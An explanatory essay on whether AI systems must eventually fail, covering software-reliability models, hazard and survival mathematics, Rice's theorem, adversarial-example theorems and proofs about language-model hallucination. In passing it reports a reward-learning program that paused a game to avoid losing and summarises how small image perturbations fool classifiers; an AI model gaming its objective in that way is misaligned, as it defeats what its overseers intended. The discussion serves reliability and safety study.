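# Do AI systems that work well at first inevitably fail over long operation?

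## What does it mean to say that an AI system will eventually fail?

Some researchers in AI safety, the study of how to keep artificial intelligence from causing harm, hold that every AI system will eventually fail, however well it works at first. If they are right, years of good service are a weak reason to give a system a job in which a mistake can kill people. Engineers who build software for aircraft and nuclear plants have argued over a similar question for decades, and much of the useful vocabulary comes from them.

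*Artificial Intelligence Safety and Cybersecurity* (Yampolskiy and Spellchecker, 2016) states the claim most plainly: "An AI designed to do X will eventually fail to do X." Roman Yampolskiy is a computer scientist at the University of Louisville; his co-author, M. S. Spellchecker of Microsoft, appears to be a joke. They generalised from a list of past AI failures. They grant that the generalisation may seem trivial but defend it as a tool for prediction. They go further about security, writing that every security system will eventually fail and telling anyone whose system has not failed yet to "just wait longer". *Predicting future AI failures from historic examples* (Yampolskiy, 2018), the later journal version, kept the claim about security systems.

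Much depends on what "fail" and "eventually" mean. At least four different claims go by the same sentence:

- The system will make some error at some time.
- It will fail dangerously, in a way its designers did not foresee, within its service life.
- It will get worse the longer it runs.
- A very powerful AI will one day fail in a way from which nobody can recover.

Yampolskiy and Spellchecker use several of these meanings. They predict that joke-writing software will sometimes not be funny, which means only that it will make some errors. They also predict that AI doctors will misdiagnose some patients "in a way a real doctor would not", which is closer to a dangerous surprise. They write that a single failure of a superintelligent system, one far more capable than people, might leave no chance of recovery. This worry is part of Yampolskiy's wider argument against the possibility of permanent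 human control of such systems. They also expect failures to become more frequent and more serious as AI becomes more capable, but that forecast is about later, stronger systems and gives no reason to think that one system will decline if left running.

### A medical image classifier

Suppose a hospital uses an AI model to sort chest X-rays into those that show signs of pneumonia and those that do not. The model reads 200 images a day and gets one in a thousand wrong, a rate that stays constant over time. (These figures are invented.) It then makes an error about once every five days, or some 365 times in five years, so it is practically certain to make errors.

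Now suppose the staff measured the model's error rate before buying it, checked which kinds of images it misreads, and had a radiologist read every X-ray as well. If the radiologist catches the errors that matter, the model can run for its five years without a dangerous, unforeseen failure. Its chance of misreading an image also stays the same throughout.

This shows only that an inevitable error need not involve danger, surprise or decline. Any of the assumptions can be false in a real hospital. The radiologist may come to trust the model and stop looking closely, for example, or the hospital may buy a scanner whose images differ from those the model learned from. Whether the assumptions hold is a question of fact, which the sentence about X does not settle. It is also possible for a system to err only once while it is in use, with no decline beforehand, and kill someone on that occasion.

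*Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues) defines dependability as the ability to avoid failures that are more frequent and more severe than is acceptable. By this definition, a classifier with 365 minor errors may be dependable, while a shutdown system with one fatal error is not. Someone has to decide beforehand what is acceptable, and people will disagree about it. But a critic who wants to keep a system out of a hospital has to show more than that it will make errors. The critic needs something like the sociologist Charles Perrow's claim that certain complex technologies will fail in dangerous and unforeseen ways.

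### Faults, failures and wear

A failure occurs when a system does not do what was required of it. Avižienis and colleagues also count it as a failure when a system follows its specification exactly but the specification described the job badly. A fault is the defect that causes a failure, and it can be in the program, the model or the specification. Faults can stay dormant for a long time. When a fault is activated, it first corrupts the system's internal state, and many such corruptions never reach the user.

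A system's operating conditions are the inputs and circumstances it encounters in use, and how often it encounters each. Its hazard rate is the chance that it will fail in the next short interval, given that it has not failed so far.

The hazard rate of a metal part under repeated load rises with age. A bracket that was sound when new may break in its tenth year because small cracks grew during the first nine. Software does not age this way. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli point out that hardware wears out, breaks and suffers from radiation, whereas a program's faults are present from the start and remain throughout its life. They had in mind programs that may take in 10 to 100 inputs a second, such as those that control aircraft.

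In Butler and Finelli's model of how such a program fails, the program receives a stream of inputs from the outside world and gives a right or wrong answer to each. Let p be the chance of a wrong answer on any one input, and K the number of inputs per unit of time. If p is small and constant, failures occur at random at a steady rate of about K × p. For the X-ray classifier that is 200 × 0.001, or 0.2 failures a day, and the rate does not change with the model's age. Butler and Finelli say that they assume p is constant. That assumption can be wrong, because a running program may use up memory over weeks, and the world may come to differ from the data on which a model was trained. Neither process resembles metal fatigue, and a program can be free of both.

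A program given the same input in the same state does the same thing. Littlewood (2000), in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, explains that if a program failed once on a particular input, it will fail on that input every time until somebody removes the fault. Software failure is still a matter of chance because nobody knows when an input of that kind will next turn up. To say that software will eventually fail therefore means that it will at some point receive an input that makes it fail.

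A software fault can take thousands of years of operation, on average, to cause a failure. Littlewood reports data that E. N. Adams published in 1984 on faults in nine large IBM products, grouped by how often each fault would appear. In every product, about a third of the faults were in the slowest group, each appearing about once in 5,000 years. Roughly one in a hundred or fewer were in the fastest group, each appearing about once in 19 months. A fault from the slowest group can easily remain in a product for its whole service life without causing a failure. Yampolskiy and Spellchecker support their pessimism partly by remarking that all programs have bugs. Even if that is so, a bug does not imply a failure in any period that a user cares about. A program with many rare faults may still fail within such a period, because the faults' rates add up.

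How long a system runs before it fails also depends on where it is used. Littlewood notes that the reliability of the same operating system can differ greatly from one site to another, because different users trigger different faults. A failure rate for a classifier that reads medical scans is therefore incomplete without the hospital, or at least the kind of patient and scanner, to which it applies.

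A trained model fits this account with some changes. The author of a hand-written program sets out its rules, and a fault is a place where those rules differ from what the job required. The developers of a pneumonia classifier collect X-rays with known diagnoses instead of writing rules, and a training procedure adjusts a large set of numbers until the model's answers mostly match those diagnoses. Yampolskiy and Spellchecker accordingly divide AI failures into mistakes during learning and mistakes during performance. During learning, a model can pick up something that merely correlates with its target. In a story they repeat, a vision system meant to recognise tanks learned to distinguish the backgrounds of the photographs instead. Systems that learn from reward can fail in a similar way, as when a program paused a game to avoid losing.

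Once training stops, the numbers don't change, and a fault of this kind behaves much like a fault in other software: it is present from the first day and appears when an X-ray triggers it. But there is no faulty line for an engineer to find and correct. There is also no full specification to check the model against, because nobody can completely describe what pneumonia looks like on film. Butler and Finelli could treat a program as either correct or incorrect with respect to its specification, whereas the buyers of a classifier accept from the start that it will be wrong about some patients, without a reliable way to tell which.

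### What the 2016 timeline supports

Yampolskiy and Spellchecker offer as evidence a timeline of 16 AI failures from 1959 to 2016. It includes a Soviet early-warning system that falsely reported a nuclear attack in 1983, a phone assistant that began calling its user "Ambulance" after being told "call me an ambulance", and a fatal crash of a self-driving car. Ten of the 16 entries date from 2015 and 2016, and the authors see an exponential trend. They left out failures due to hacking and listed only the first occurrence of each kind of failure.

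Some of the entries are weak evidence that AI systems eventually fail. One is the General Problem Solver, a 1959 program that failed to solve real-world problems. It never did what its builders hoped, so it is hardly a case of a system that worked and then broke down. Another is the Go program that lost a game to a human champion in 2016. The same paper lists its victory over that champion among the year's breakthroughs. Losing one game in a match the program won is a failure in the sense of making some error, but nobody would call the program itself a failure because of it.

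The larger problem is that the timeline records only failures. Calculating how often AI systems fail also requires the number of occasions on which they could have failed. If AI systems were ten times as common in 2016 as in 2010, and the press paid them more attention, the entries would cluster in the later years even if each system had become safer. The timeline also lists only the first occurrence of each kind of failure, and leaving out repetitions makes a trend even harder to identify.

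Larger collections of incidents have the same problem. The AI Incident Database is a public archive of cases in which AI caused or nearly caused harm. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) says the database has 362 incidents for 2025, up from 233 in 2024 and fewer than 100 a year until 2022. The rise is consistent with the 2016 forecast that failures would become more frequent, but it may also reflect more use and more reporting. Stanford HAI warns that coverage is skewed towards English-language media and conspicuous cases.

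Self-driving cars, for which better records exist, show how badly a count can mislead. California requires companies that test them to report every collision and the miles they drive. Abraham, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens*, compared those reports with the press-based entries in the AI Incident Database from January 2019 to February 2025. The two monthly series barely moved together (a correlation of 0.12, where 1 would be a perfect correlation). In the four years for which they had mileage, the number of incidents in the database stayed flat while the number per million miles declined. The decline was not statistically significant, so it doesn't prove that the cars became safer, but it does show that the count and the rate can follow different trends.

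The rate of harm is harder to calculate for medical AI because it is unclear what to divide the number of harms by. *The Denominator Problem in AI Governance* (Santoro, 2026) lists three candidates: every output a model produces, every decision a clinician makes in response to an output, and every patient visit during which a model was active. One hospital stay can trigger hundreds of outputs, so the same set of harms would give a much lower rate per output than per visit.

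The timeline is evidence that failures recur across very different kinds of AI system: chatbots, trading software, image taggers, robots and cars. Anyone who says that a new AI system for a messy real-world task will never err is claiming an exception to a broad pattern. The record has grown much larger since then. *Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026) covers 9,001 incidents between January 2016 and September 2026, drawn from three public databases. The 1,901 incidents that it could match to company filings included 22 of the 24 types of risk in a standard classification. About two thirds of the full set came from a monitor that groups news reports, so this collection gives no failure rate either. An incident also need not be a failure in the engineer's sense, since a deepfake tool that produces a convincing fake for a swindler has done what its user required.

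Taken literally, the sentence about X has an exception. Yampolskiy and Spellchecker themselves record that computers learned to play a perfect game of checkers in 2007, and a program that plays perfectly does not fail at checkers, at least while its hardware works. They could answer that hardware eventually breaks, but that is true of any machine and has little to do with AI. The exception is narrow, though, because checkers has fixed rules and a limited board, unlike a hospital.

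Someone who claims that an AI system will eventually fail can answer any record of success with "just wait longer." Herley (2016), in *Unfalsifiability of security claims*, points out that a claim that something will happen, with no time limit, can be verified but never falsified. For example, no length of time without a theft can disprove the claim that a thief will guess a weak password. Herley reports that he had used a six-letter password at a large online shop for fifteen years without incident, but someone making that claim could still tell him to wait.

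To support their prediction, Yampolskiy and Spellchecker list many precautions that have been defeated, such as locks that were picked, vaults that were robbed, and aircraft that were hijacked. The list shows that each kind of precaution has failed somewhere, but not that every lock or flight fails, and most flights are not hijacked. Security is also a special case, because attackers deliberately search for the input that triggers a fault, while nobody chooses a patient's X-ray for that purpose.

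A claim that nobody can refute may still be true, and probability theory or the way people build software may give good reasons to believe it. But the absence of a refutation is not evidence for it. A time limit makes the claim testable. For example, a hospital can find that the statement "This classifier, with a radiologist checking it, will miss a treatable case within two years" is false.

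## Does a small chance of failure make failure certain in the end?

A common argument for inevitable failure is that a system with some chance of failing each hour, however small, will eventually fail if it runs forever. This follows only if the sum of the hourly chances grows without limit. Software does not always meet that condition, because people repair it and because it may contain no relevant fault to begin with.

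### Adding up the hazard

The survival probability S(t) is the chance that a system runs without failure up to time t. To calculate it, divide the time into short intervals. If the chance of failing in one interval is h, the chance of getting through it is 1 − h, and the chance of getting through all the intervals is the product of these terms. When h is small, 1 − h is almost exactly exp(−h), where exp(x) means the number e (about 2.718) raised to the power x. Multiplying exponentials amounts to adding their exponents, so

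S(t) = exp(−H(t))

where H(t) is the total hazard, the sum of all the small chances up to time t. The total is not itself a probability and can exceed 1.

A system with a constant hazard of 1 in 10,000 per hour accumulates a total hazard of 0.876 over the 8,760 hours in a year, so its probability of surviving the year is exp(−0.876), or about 42%. After ten years the total is 8.76 and the survival probability is 0.016%, or roughly 1 in 6,400. Under any constant hazard above zero, the survival probability approaches zero over time, and the size of the hazard only determines how fast.

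A small chance of failure can take a very long time to produce one. The rarest faults in the IBM products that Adams studied each appeared about once in 5,000 years. Failure from such a fault would be certain if the product ran forever. Over a service life of 20 years, though, one such fault adds 0.004 to the total hazard, so the chance that it never causes a failure is 99.6%. A hundred such faults add 0.4, and the chance of no failure drops to 67%.

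The usual models of how long things last assume eventual failure. *Assessing Product Reliability*, part of a statistics handbook from the US standards institute NIST, introduces them with populations of parts that dwindle "until all have eventually failed". That assumption is reasonable for the handbook's example of car fuel pumps, about 30% of which fail within five years. But an engineer who fits such a model to software assumes, before looking at any data, that the software will eventually fail.

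### When the total stops growing

The survival probability falls to zero if and only if the total hazard grows without limit, as *Modifying Survival Models To Accommodate Thresholding Behavior* (2022) derives from the formula above. If the total levels off at a finite number, some chance of never failing remains. Statisticians sometimes call this chance the "cure fraction", according to *Is there a cap on longevity?* (2021), a review of the statistics of extreme old age. The term fits patients whose disease never returns after treatment.

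For example, if a system's hazard totals 0.1 in its first year and half as much in each later year, the total over all years is 0.1 + 0.05 + 0.025 + … = 0.2. The chance that the system never fails is therefore exp(−0.2), or about 82%. It will probably run for ever, even though its hazard never reaches zero and it could fail at any moment.

A falling hazard keeps eventual failure from being certain only if it falls fast enough. Engineers often describe lifetimes with the Weibull curve, which researchers have also fitted to AI agents. Its total hazard up to time t is (t/η)^k, where η sets the time scale and k is the shape. The hazard rises with age if k is above 1 and falls if k is below 1. With a shape of 0.6, and η chosen so that the total after one year is again 0.1, the hazard drops from 0.06 a year after one year to less than 0.01 a year after a hundred. The total still grows without limit,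 reaching about 0.4 after ten years, 1.6 after a hundred and 6.3 after a thousand, which gives survival probabilities of 67%, 20% and 0.2%.

These two systems are equally likely to survive their first year. Whether they must eventually fail depends on their hazards long after that, when there are no observations, so a few years of improving figures cannot settle the question. Anyone who claims that a system may never fail needs a reason to expect its hazard to drop quickly, and anyone who claims that it must fail needs a reason to expect the hazard to persist.

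### Removing faults as they appear

Repairing faults can lower the hazard. In *A Conservative Theory for Long Term Reliability Growth Prediction*, Bishop and Bloomfield (1996) calculated how unreliable a program can still be after people have used it for some time and removed each fault when it caused a failure. The British nuclear industry funded the research.

The derivation starts with a single fault that would cause λ failures per hour. The chance that it has not yet shown itself after T hours, and so is still in the program, is exp(−λT). If it is still there, it contributes λ to the program's failure rate, and otherwise it contributes nothing. Its expected contribution is therefore

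λ × exp(−λT)

This is small if λ is small, because the fault rarely causes a failure. It is also small if λ is large, because the fault has almost certainly appeared and gone. To find the maximum between these extremes, differentiate with respect to λ, which gives exp(−λT) × (1 − λT), and set the result to zero. The worst value is λ = 1/T, and the expected contribution is then 1/(eT). No fault can contribute more than this on average, whatever its rate. For a program that began with N faults,

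expected failure rate after T hours ≤ N/(eT)

A program that starts with 10 faults would fail on average at most about once in 2,700 hours after 10,000 hours of use, and at most about once in 27,000 hours after 100,000. The calculation requires an estimate of the initial number of faults, but no record of past failures. It is pessimistic because it gives every fault the worst possible failure rate. Bishop and Bloomfield found that if the faults' rates were spread evenly across five orders of magnitude, the program's true failure rate would be about a quarter of the calculated maximum.

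The bound does not show that a program can escape failure for ever. It falls in proportion to 1/T, and a hazard that falls in this way still adds up without limit, though very slowly. Bishop and Bloomfield (2002), in *Worst Case Reliability Prediction Based on a Prior Estimate of Residual Defects*, therefore calculated the survival probability directly. For one fault, the chance of running for a further time t without failure after T hours of use and repair is

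R(t|T) = (1 − exp(−λT)) + exp(−λT) × exp(−λt)

The first term is the chance that the fault has already appeared and been removed, in which case the program never fails again. The second is the chance that the fault is still there but stays dormant for the further time t. As t increases, the second term approaches zero while the first stays constant, so the chance of survival never drops below the first term. That minimum is 63% if λ is 1/T and 95% if λ is 3/T. The more active fault gives the better long-term prospect because earlier use is more likely to have exposed it.

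In practice, nobody knows λ for a fault that has not appeared. Bishop and Bloomfield dealt with this by finding, for each future period t, the value of λ that makes survival least likely. It is ln(1 + t/T)/t, where ln is the natural logarithm, and it gives the lower bound

R(t|T) ≥ 1 − t/(t + T) × exp(−(T/t) × ln(1 + t/T))

This comes to 0.75 for a further period as long as the first (t = T), 0.285 for 10T and 0.055 for 100T. (The paper's table has 0.265 and 0.55 for the last two, which do not agree with its formula.) A program with one initial fault and a year of use and repair has at least a 75% chance of another year without failure, but its guaranteed chance of running for the next hundred years without failure is only about 5%.

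These worst-case figures fall towards zero as the period grows, even though the chance of avoiding failure stays above some fixed positive value for any particular fault. This happens because the worst λ depends on the period. It is 0.69/T for a further period of T but 0.046/T for a period of 100T, and no single fault can have both rates. So a program with one fault, repaired in this way, always has some chance of never failing again, but we can't put a lower bound above zero on that chance without knowing the fault's rate.

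### The chance that there was no fault

The probability of survival can have a definite lower limit if the program may have had no faults to begin with. Suppose nine out of ten programs built in a certain way have no faults and the tenth has one. The fault-free programs will never fail, so a program picked at random from this group has at least a 0.9 probability of surviving, however long it runs. The table gives Bishop and Bloomfield's worst-case results for several starting assumptions.

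| Faults at the start | Survival for a further T | For 10T | For 100T |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% chance of one fault | 0.975 | 0.928 | 0.905 |
| 50% chance of one fault | 0.875 | 0.642 | 0.527 |
| One fault | 0.75 | 0.285 | 0.055 |
| Five faults | 0.237 | 0.002 | less than 0.000001 |

Rushby, Littlewood and Strigini (2014), in *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness*, put the same idea in a form suited to aircraft, without any repair. They count demands, occasions on which the system has to work, such as flights. Let p be the probability that the software is fault-free, and q the chance that it fails on any one demand if it is faulty. The probability of surviving n demands is

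p + (1 − p) × (1 − q)^n

With p = 0.9 and q = 1 in 10,000, the chance of surviving 10,000 demands is about 94%. For a million demands it is 90%, and it stays there however many more follow. Medical statisticians use a formula of the same form, with the proportion of patients who are cured in place of p (*A Tutorial for Evaluating Cure Model Appropriateness*, 2026).

The formula also satisfies the condition about the total hazard. For a buyer who does not know whether a program has a fault, the total never exceeds about 0.105, since exp(−0.105) is 0.9. The hazard falls with time even though no program changes, because the faulty programs gradually fail and a growing share of those still running are sound.

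The 0.9 describes the group of programs, or the strength of the evidence about one of them. The cure-model tutorial likewise warns that its formula describes proportions of a population and is poor at classifying individuals. If a program has a fault that its operating conditions trigger at a steady rate, and nobody repairs the fault, the program will eventually fail, and the popular argument is correct for that program.

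For this reason Strigini and Povyakalo (2013), in *Software fault-freeness and reliability predictions*, doubt that regulators or the public would accept the floor as sufficient. They imagine avionics software with a 90% chance of having no catastrophic fault and a 10% chance of having one that causes a failure on one flight in a hundred. Few people would board that aircraft, so they would also require evidence that the software rarely fails even if it is faulty. A single failure would also remove the floor, because a cautious assessor would then rule out fault-freeness, as Salako and Muhammad (2025) point out in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*.

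Bishop and Bloomfield thought it hard to construct a convincing argument for a figure such as 0.9, and whether anyone can is a separate dispute about how software is built. But a safety assessor can disregard harmless faults, which makes the requirement easier to meet. Bishop and Bloomfield mention systems in which only 3 to 10% of faults were hazardous. If a program has 10 faults and 5% are hazardous, the expected number of hazardous faults is 0.5, so the chance of never having a dangerous failure is at least 50%.

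### Repairs that fail and conditions that change

Bishop and Bloomfield's results depend on the assumptions that each fault is removed completely the first time it causes a failure, and that removing it does not affect the others. They also assume that operating conditions stay the same, so each fault's failure rate is constant. Their 1996 paper examines what happens when these assumptions are false.

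If engineers need d failures to diagnose each fault, the bound rises in proportion, to Nd/(eT). A bad repair can also replace the old fault with a new one, and testing time for the new fault starts only at the repair. Bishop and Bloomfield found an example when they checked the bound against an experiment with three programs that had 31 distinct faults in total. Most of the times between failures were longer than the predicted minimum, but one was far shorter because a correction had introduced a new fault.

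They argue that occasional bad repairs matter little in the long run, since later use exposes the new faults too. This holds only if engineers eventually stop introducing new faults. If every upgrade adds as many faults as engineers have removed since the last one, and the new faults cause failures about as often, the hazard stops falling and its total over time grows without limit. Salako and Muhammad recall that Littlewood and Wright proposed a more cautious approach in 1997, which assumes that the repair made after a failure has not changed the software's reliability.

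Changing conditions have a similar effect. If a program has several modes of operation, running it for years in one mode doesn't test for faults that only another mode can trigger. When users switch to a new mode, the failure rate can jump, and the time that counts towards T for those faults starts from zero. Bishop and Bloomfield found a possible example in records of telephone exchanges, which were sometimes unreliable even after long use, apparently because engineers were installing the equipment at new sites. They expect the bound to apply again once the system has run in all its modes. A system in a hospital that keeps getting new scanners and new kinds of patient may never reach that point.

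Trained models fit the repair assumption badly. When developers retrain a classifier on the X-rays it misread, they adjust the same numbers that produce all its other answers, so correcting some errors can cause others. It is also unclear how to count the N faults of such a model. If the developers don't retrain the model, its faults remain, and the constant-hazard calculation applies in stable conditions.

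### Many copies of one system

The number of copies in use matters as much as the length of time. If a system fails on average once in ten million hours, one copy running continuously has less than a 0.1% chance of failing in a year. A thousand copies run for a total of 8.76 million hours in that year, so their total hazard is 0.876, the same as that of the single system with a hazard of 1 in 10,000 per hour. The manufacturer therefore has about a 58% chance each year of seeing at least one failure, though a customer with one copy may never see any.

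Aviation's strict safety targets come from this kind of arithmetic. In *FM and Argument-based Safety Cases*, Rushby considers 1,000 aircraft of one type that each fly 3,000 hours a year for 33 years, or about 100 million hours in total. Each aircraft has ten software-based systems whose failure could be catastrophic, so each system is limited to one failure per billion hours. If all ten systems failed at that rate, the expected number of catastrophic failures over the fleet's life would still be one, and the chance of at least one would be about 63%.

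All copies of a program contain the same faults, unlike copies of a metal part. If each of 1,000 brackets had an independent 90% chance of being sound, the chance that all of them were sound would be practically zero. But if a program has a 90% chance of being fault-free, there is a 90% chance that all 1,000 copies are fault-free, so adding aircraft does not lower the floor. A shared fault can, however, affect many copies at once, for example on a particular date. The 58% figure assumes that each copy encounters the conditions that trigger a fault independently of the others.

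With a fleet, engineers can also learn from one copy's failure and repair all the others. Bishop (2013) calculates the effect in *Does Software have to be Ultra Reliable in Safety Critical Systems?*. If engineers have a probability p_fix of diagnosing and correctly repairing the fault after each failure, and the fleet stops operating while they try, a single fault causes 1/p_fix failures on average over unlimited time, and N faults cause at most N/p_fix. Without repair, the expected number of failures grows for as long as the fleet operates.

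In Bishop's example, an avionics system has one dangerous fault, engineers have a 10% chance of fixing it after each failure, and one failure in a thousand leads to an accident. The expected totals over the life of the fleet are ten failures and 0.01 accidents, however large the fleet becomes. If the aircraft keep flying while each repair takes three months, and the fleet grows by ten units a month, the totals are at most about 21 failures and 0.021 accidents. These figures depend on Bishop's estimates and assume that repairs add no new faults. He acknowledges that regulators did not accept arguments of this type, which allow a higher risk for early users in exchange for a low average risk over the system's lifetime.

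## Do mathematical theorems show that learned systems must fail?

In stable conditions, a system that nobody repairs can run forever without failing only if it has no fault that those conditions trigger. Some researchers think mathematics rules this out for AI. They cite theorems about the limits of checking programs, the geometry of images, and language models (the programs behind chatbots). The dispute is more about whether these theorems imply anything about how often a system fails in use than about the proofs themselves.

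### The limits of checking programs

In 1936 Alan Turing proved that no program can solve the halting problem, which is to determine, for every program and every input, whether the program will eventually stop or run for ever. If such a checker existed, someone could use it to write a second program that takes the text of any program, checks whether that program would stop when given its own text, and does the opposite. Given its own text, this second program would stop exactly when the checker predicted that it wouldn't, so the checker would be wrong about it.

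Rice's theorem of 1953 extends this result to every non-trivial property of the behaviour of programs, showing that all such properties are undecidable (*Lecture Notes on Algorithmic Information Theory*, 2025). A property is non-trivial if some programs have it and others lack it, and undecidable if no procedure can correctly determine, for every program, whether the program has it. Even the question "does this program add 1 to any number it receives?" is undecidable.

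The standard proof, which appears in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (2026), turns a checker for any such property into a checker for halting. Suppose a tool could determine whether any given program ever orders a lethal dose of a drug. For any program M and input w, we can write a new program that runs M on w without carrying out M's actions, then orders a lethal dose if that run ends. The new program orders a lethal dose if and only if M halts on w. The tool would therefore solve the halting problem, so it cannot exist.

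The theorem concerns a single procedure that has to handle every program, and a particular program may be easy to prove safe. Imagine a drug pump that gets its hourly dose from an AI model, with a short program in between:

1. Wait up to one second for a number from the model.
2. If no number arrives, deliver 0 units.
3. If the number is below 0, deliver 0 units.
4. If the number is above 10, deliver 10 units.
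5. Otherwise, deliver the number of units requested.

Every case gives a dose between 0 and 10 units, so the program never orders more than 10, whatever the model does and even if nobody can prove anything about the model. Because of the time limit, nobody needs to know whether the model would ever have stopped. But the proof does not show that the dose is right. Eight units may be too much for a child, and zero may harm a patient who needs the drug. The proof also assumes that the hardware works. Engineers have completed proofs of this kind for much larger programs.

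*On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* (2024) uses Rice's theorem to show that no procedure can decide, for an arbitrary AI system, whether it will always meet a given objective. The paper concludes that developers should build systems with guarantees from the start instead of trying to check arbitrary ones afterwards. An incomplete checking tool can also be useful. It can output "safe" when it finds a proof and "don't know" otherwise, and a cautious builder can reject every system in the second group, although some of those will be safe.

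Undecidability is hardly the obstacle to verifying a trained image classifier. The classifier does a fixed number of calculations on each image and then stops, and the number of possible images is finite, so in principle someone could test them all. In practice there are far too many, about 10^24,082 even for grey images of 100 by 100 pixels with 256 shades, and nobody has a list of the correct answers. This is good reason to doubt that anyone can verify the classifier completely, but it isn't evidence that the classifier will fail, because a system can be safe even if nobody can prove it.

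### Images that lie close to a mistake

An adversarial example is an input altered slightly to make a model give a wrong answer. Researchers first demonstrated adversarial images in 2013, and attackers soon defeated most of the defences that followed. In *Are adversarial examples inevitable?* (2018), Shafahi, Huang and colleagues therefore looked for limits that apply to every possible classifier.

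Their proof treats an image described by n numbers as a point in a space of n dimensions. The simplest version places all the images on a sphere with radius 1. On an ordinary globe, about 55% of the surface lies either in the southern hemisphere or within a distance of 0.1 from it (about 6 degrees of latitude). On a sphere in 1,000 dimensions, at least 99.6% of the surface lies either in any given hemisphere or within 0.1 of it.

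The argument then goes as follows:

1. Take a label, such as "cat", that the classifier gives to at most half of the sphere. The other labels together cover at least half.
2. Enlarge the region with the other labels by a small distance ε in every direction. By a theorem called an isoperimetric inequality, the enlarged region covers at least as much as an enlarged half-sphere would, which in many dimensions is nearly everything.
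3. The points outside the enlarged region are safe: the classifier labels them "cat", and no change of size ε alters that. They cover at most √(π/8) × exp(−(n − 1)ε²/2) of the sphere.
4. Real cat images might crowd into this small safe region. But if they are nowhere more than V times as dense as images spread evenly over the sphere, the chance that a random cat image is safe is at most V times the safe fraction.

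So if V is moderate and n is large, the classifier either gets a random cat image wrong or can be fooled by a small change to it. The proof makes no assumption about how the classifier works, but it depends heavily on V.

Shafahi and colleagues prove a similar result for a cube, which is more realistic because pixel values have a minimum and a maximum. With U as the highest density of cat images relative to an even spread, the chance that an image is misclassified or has an adversarial example within ε is at least

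1 − U × exp(−πε²)/(2πε)

Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026) gave this form in *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control* and corrected a misprint in the exponent.

A colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels consists of 150,528 numbers. If ε is 10, which amounts to changing each number by about 2.6% of its range, the factor multiplying U is about 10^−138. Nearly every image then has an adversarial example unless U is around 10^138 or more. Densities that high are easy to reach in so many dimensions. If no number in any cat photograph fell in the brightest 1% of its range, cat photographs would occupy at most 0.99^150,528 of the cube, or about 10^−657. Their density would be at least 10^657, which is too high for the bound to guarantee that any adversarial examples exist.

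Real photographs are much more restricted than this, because neighbouring pixels tend to have similar colours. Shafahi and colleagues recognised this problem and considered enlarging images of handwritten digits by replacing each pixel with a block of identical pixels. They proved that the extra dimensions do not make the digits fundamentally easier to attack. They concluded that the question in their title is "ill-posed", because the limit depends on the data, the attacker's strength and how changes are measured.

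Pal, Sulam and Vidal proved in 2023 that a classifier can resist small changes to images only if at least one class occupies a volume that shrinks exponentially as the number of dimensions, n, grows. If the classes are also far enough apart, a robust classifier exists. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues tested the volume condition on photographs of vegetable seeds, photographs of food and AI-generated pictures. They estimated the volume of a box around each class and expressed it as exp(−λn). For the seeds, λ averaged 0.80 at 32 by 32 pixels and 2.91 at 96 by 96, so the volume shrank even faster than exponentially. With these values, the formula for the minimum chance of an adversarial example gives a negative number, so it sets no lower limit. The volume estimates are rough because the researchers had too few photographs to fill the space and added tens of thousands of altered copies. They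 also could not test whether the classes were far enough apart.

The theorem therefore does not show that these images must have adversarial examples, but experiments have found many for current classifiers. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues trained 192 classifiers, with and without defences, and measured the mean squared change needed to fool each one on 90% of the images it had classified correctly. For the most robust classifier, this change fell about sixfold for food images and more than twentyfold for AI-generated images as the images grew from 64 to 400 pixels on a side. For food images at the highest resolution, a typical change of 0.75% of the brightness range was enough to reach the 90% threshold. That classifier had been trained on adversarial examples, which made the necessary mean squared change about 33 times as large as for the same type of network without this defence.

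It is not yet known why small changes to an image can make a classifier fail. The cause may be the geometry of the input space, the images or the networks themselves. *Existence of Adversarial Examples for Random Convolutional Networks via Isoperimetric Inequalities* (2025) focuses on the networks and proves that such changes exist for image networks with random weights, but a trained network's weights are not random. As of 2026, this vulnerability is well documented in existing classifiers, but nobody has proved that it is inevitable for natural images.

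### False statements by language models

Researchers say a language model hallucinates when it produces a plausible falsehood. Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli (2024) define hallucination more broadly in *Hallucination is Inevitable*. They treat a language model as a program that answers every question, and count any departure from a fixed set of correct answers as hallucination.

Their proof uses diagonalization, a method that Georg Cantor introduced to compare infinite sets. List all the models of some broad kind, at every stage of their training, and list all possible questions. Then choose the correct answer to question 1 so that it differs from the first model's answer, the correct answer to question 2 so that it differs from the second model's, and so on. With three models and three questions, the result might look like this:

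| | Question 1 | Question 2 | Question 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | **yes** | no | no |
| Model B | no | **no** | yes |
| Model C | yes | yes | **yes** |
| Correct answer | no | yes | no |

Every model in the list is wrong at least once. If answers can be longer than yes or no, the correct answer to each question can be chosen to differ from the answers of all the models up to that point in the list. Each model is then wrong about every question from its own position onwards, and so about infinitely many questions. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) presents a similar proof and concludes that hallucination is "pervasive rather than exceptional".

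That conclusion does not follow. The proof defines the correct answers as whatever contradicts the models, and nothing connects those answers with chemistry or the dates of battles. Because the answers are computable, a program outside the list could even give all of them. The proof shows that no model is right in every imaginable world, just as a perfect checkers program would fail in a world where checkers had different rules. Some model might still be right in this world.

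Xu and colleagues also describe tasks that real-world models must fail. One is to list every string of n letters from a two-letter alphabet. There are 2^n such strings, so any model whose running time grows more slowly than 2^n must fail when n is large. No computer could print the list at n = 100 either, since it would have about 10^30 entries. They conclude that language models should not make safety-critical decisions without human control or other outside aids. This may be good advice, but it needs support from an error rate, which their theorem doesn't provide. They acknowledge that the theorem gives little insight into probabilities.

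Suzuki, He and colleagues (2025), in *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible*, reply that an infinite set of questions can have a tiny total probability. Suppose that half of all the questions people ask are question 1, a quarter are question 2, an eighth are question 3, and so on. A model that is right about the first thirty questions and wrong about all the rest is wrong about infinitely many, but gives a wrong answer only about one time in a billion.

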